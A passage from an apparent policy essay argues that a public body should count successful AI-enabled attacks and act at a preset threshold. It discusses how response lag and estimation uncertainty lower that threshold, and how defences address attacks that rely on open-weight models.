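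A public body could measure the total and act when the total reached a stated limit, such as the 12 successful attacks a year in the earlier example. Existing work covers parts of the measurement. The UK AI Security Institute tracks capabilities and safeguards, and Concordia AI publishes its risk indices. But the institute is not a regulator, Concordia AI is not a public body, and neither has a duty to act when risk reaches a set level. The body would also need to know how many people attempt attacks and how many attacks defences stop, which tests of models don't measure.

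Some of the missing information could come from developers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, and disclose results and incidents on an ongoing basis. In its own policy, Anthropic says third parties should ideally decide which developers must submit safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their rules so that developers do not benefit from the weakest ones. Until then, auditors or standards organisations could review the arguments voluntarily.

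The body has to allow for the time a response would take. If the number of successful attacks doubles every year and new safeguards take a year to introduce, the body must act when the number reaches 6 to stay within a limit of 12. If the true number could be twice the estimate, it must act when the estimate reaches 3. The danger would still look small then, and companies would have a strong case that the body was overreacting. A legal duty to act at a level set in advance would make it harder for officials to give in.

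The body also needs powers to address the source of the risk. Suppose 9 of the 12 attacks rely on open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Shutting down every closed model would prevent only three. To reduce the other nine, the government would have to improve defences, such as by screening DNA orders or helping hospitals repair their software. Any restrictions on open-weight models would have to come before their release. At that point, a fixed baseline could show how far the total had already risen, and a rolling baseline could show how much the next release would add.
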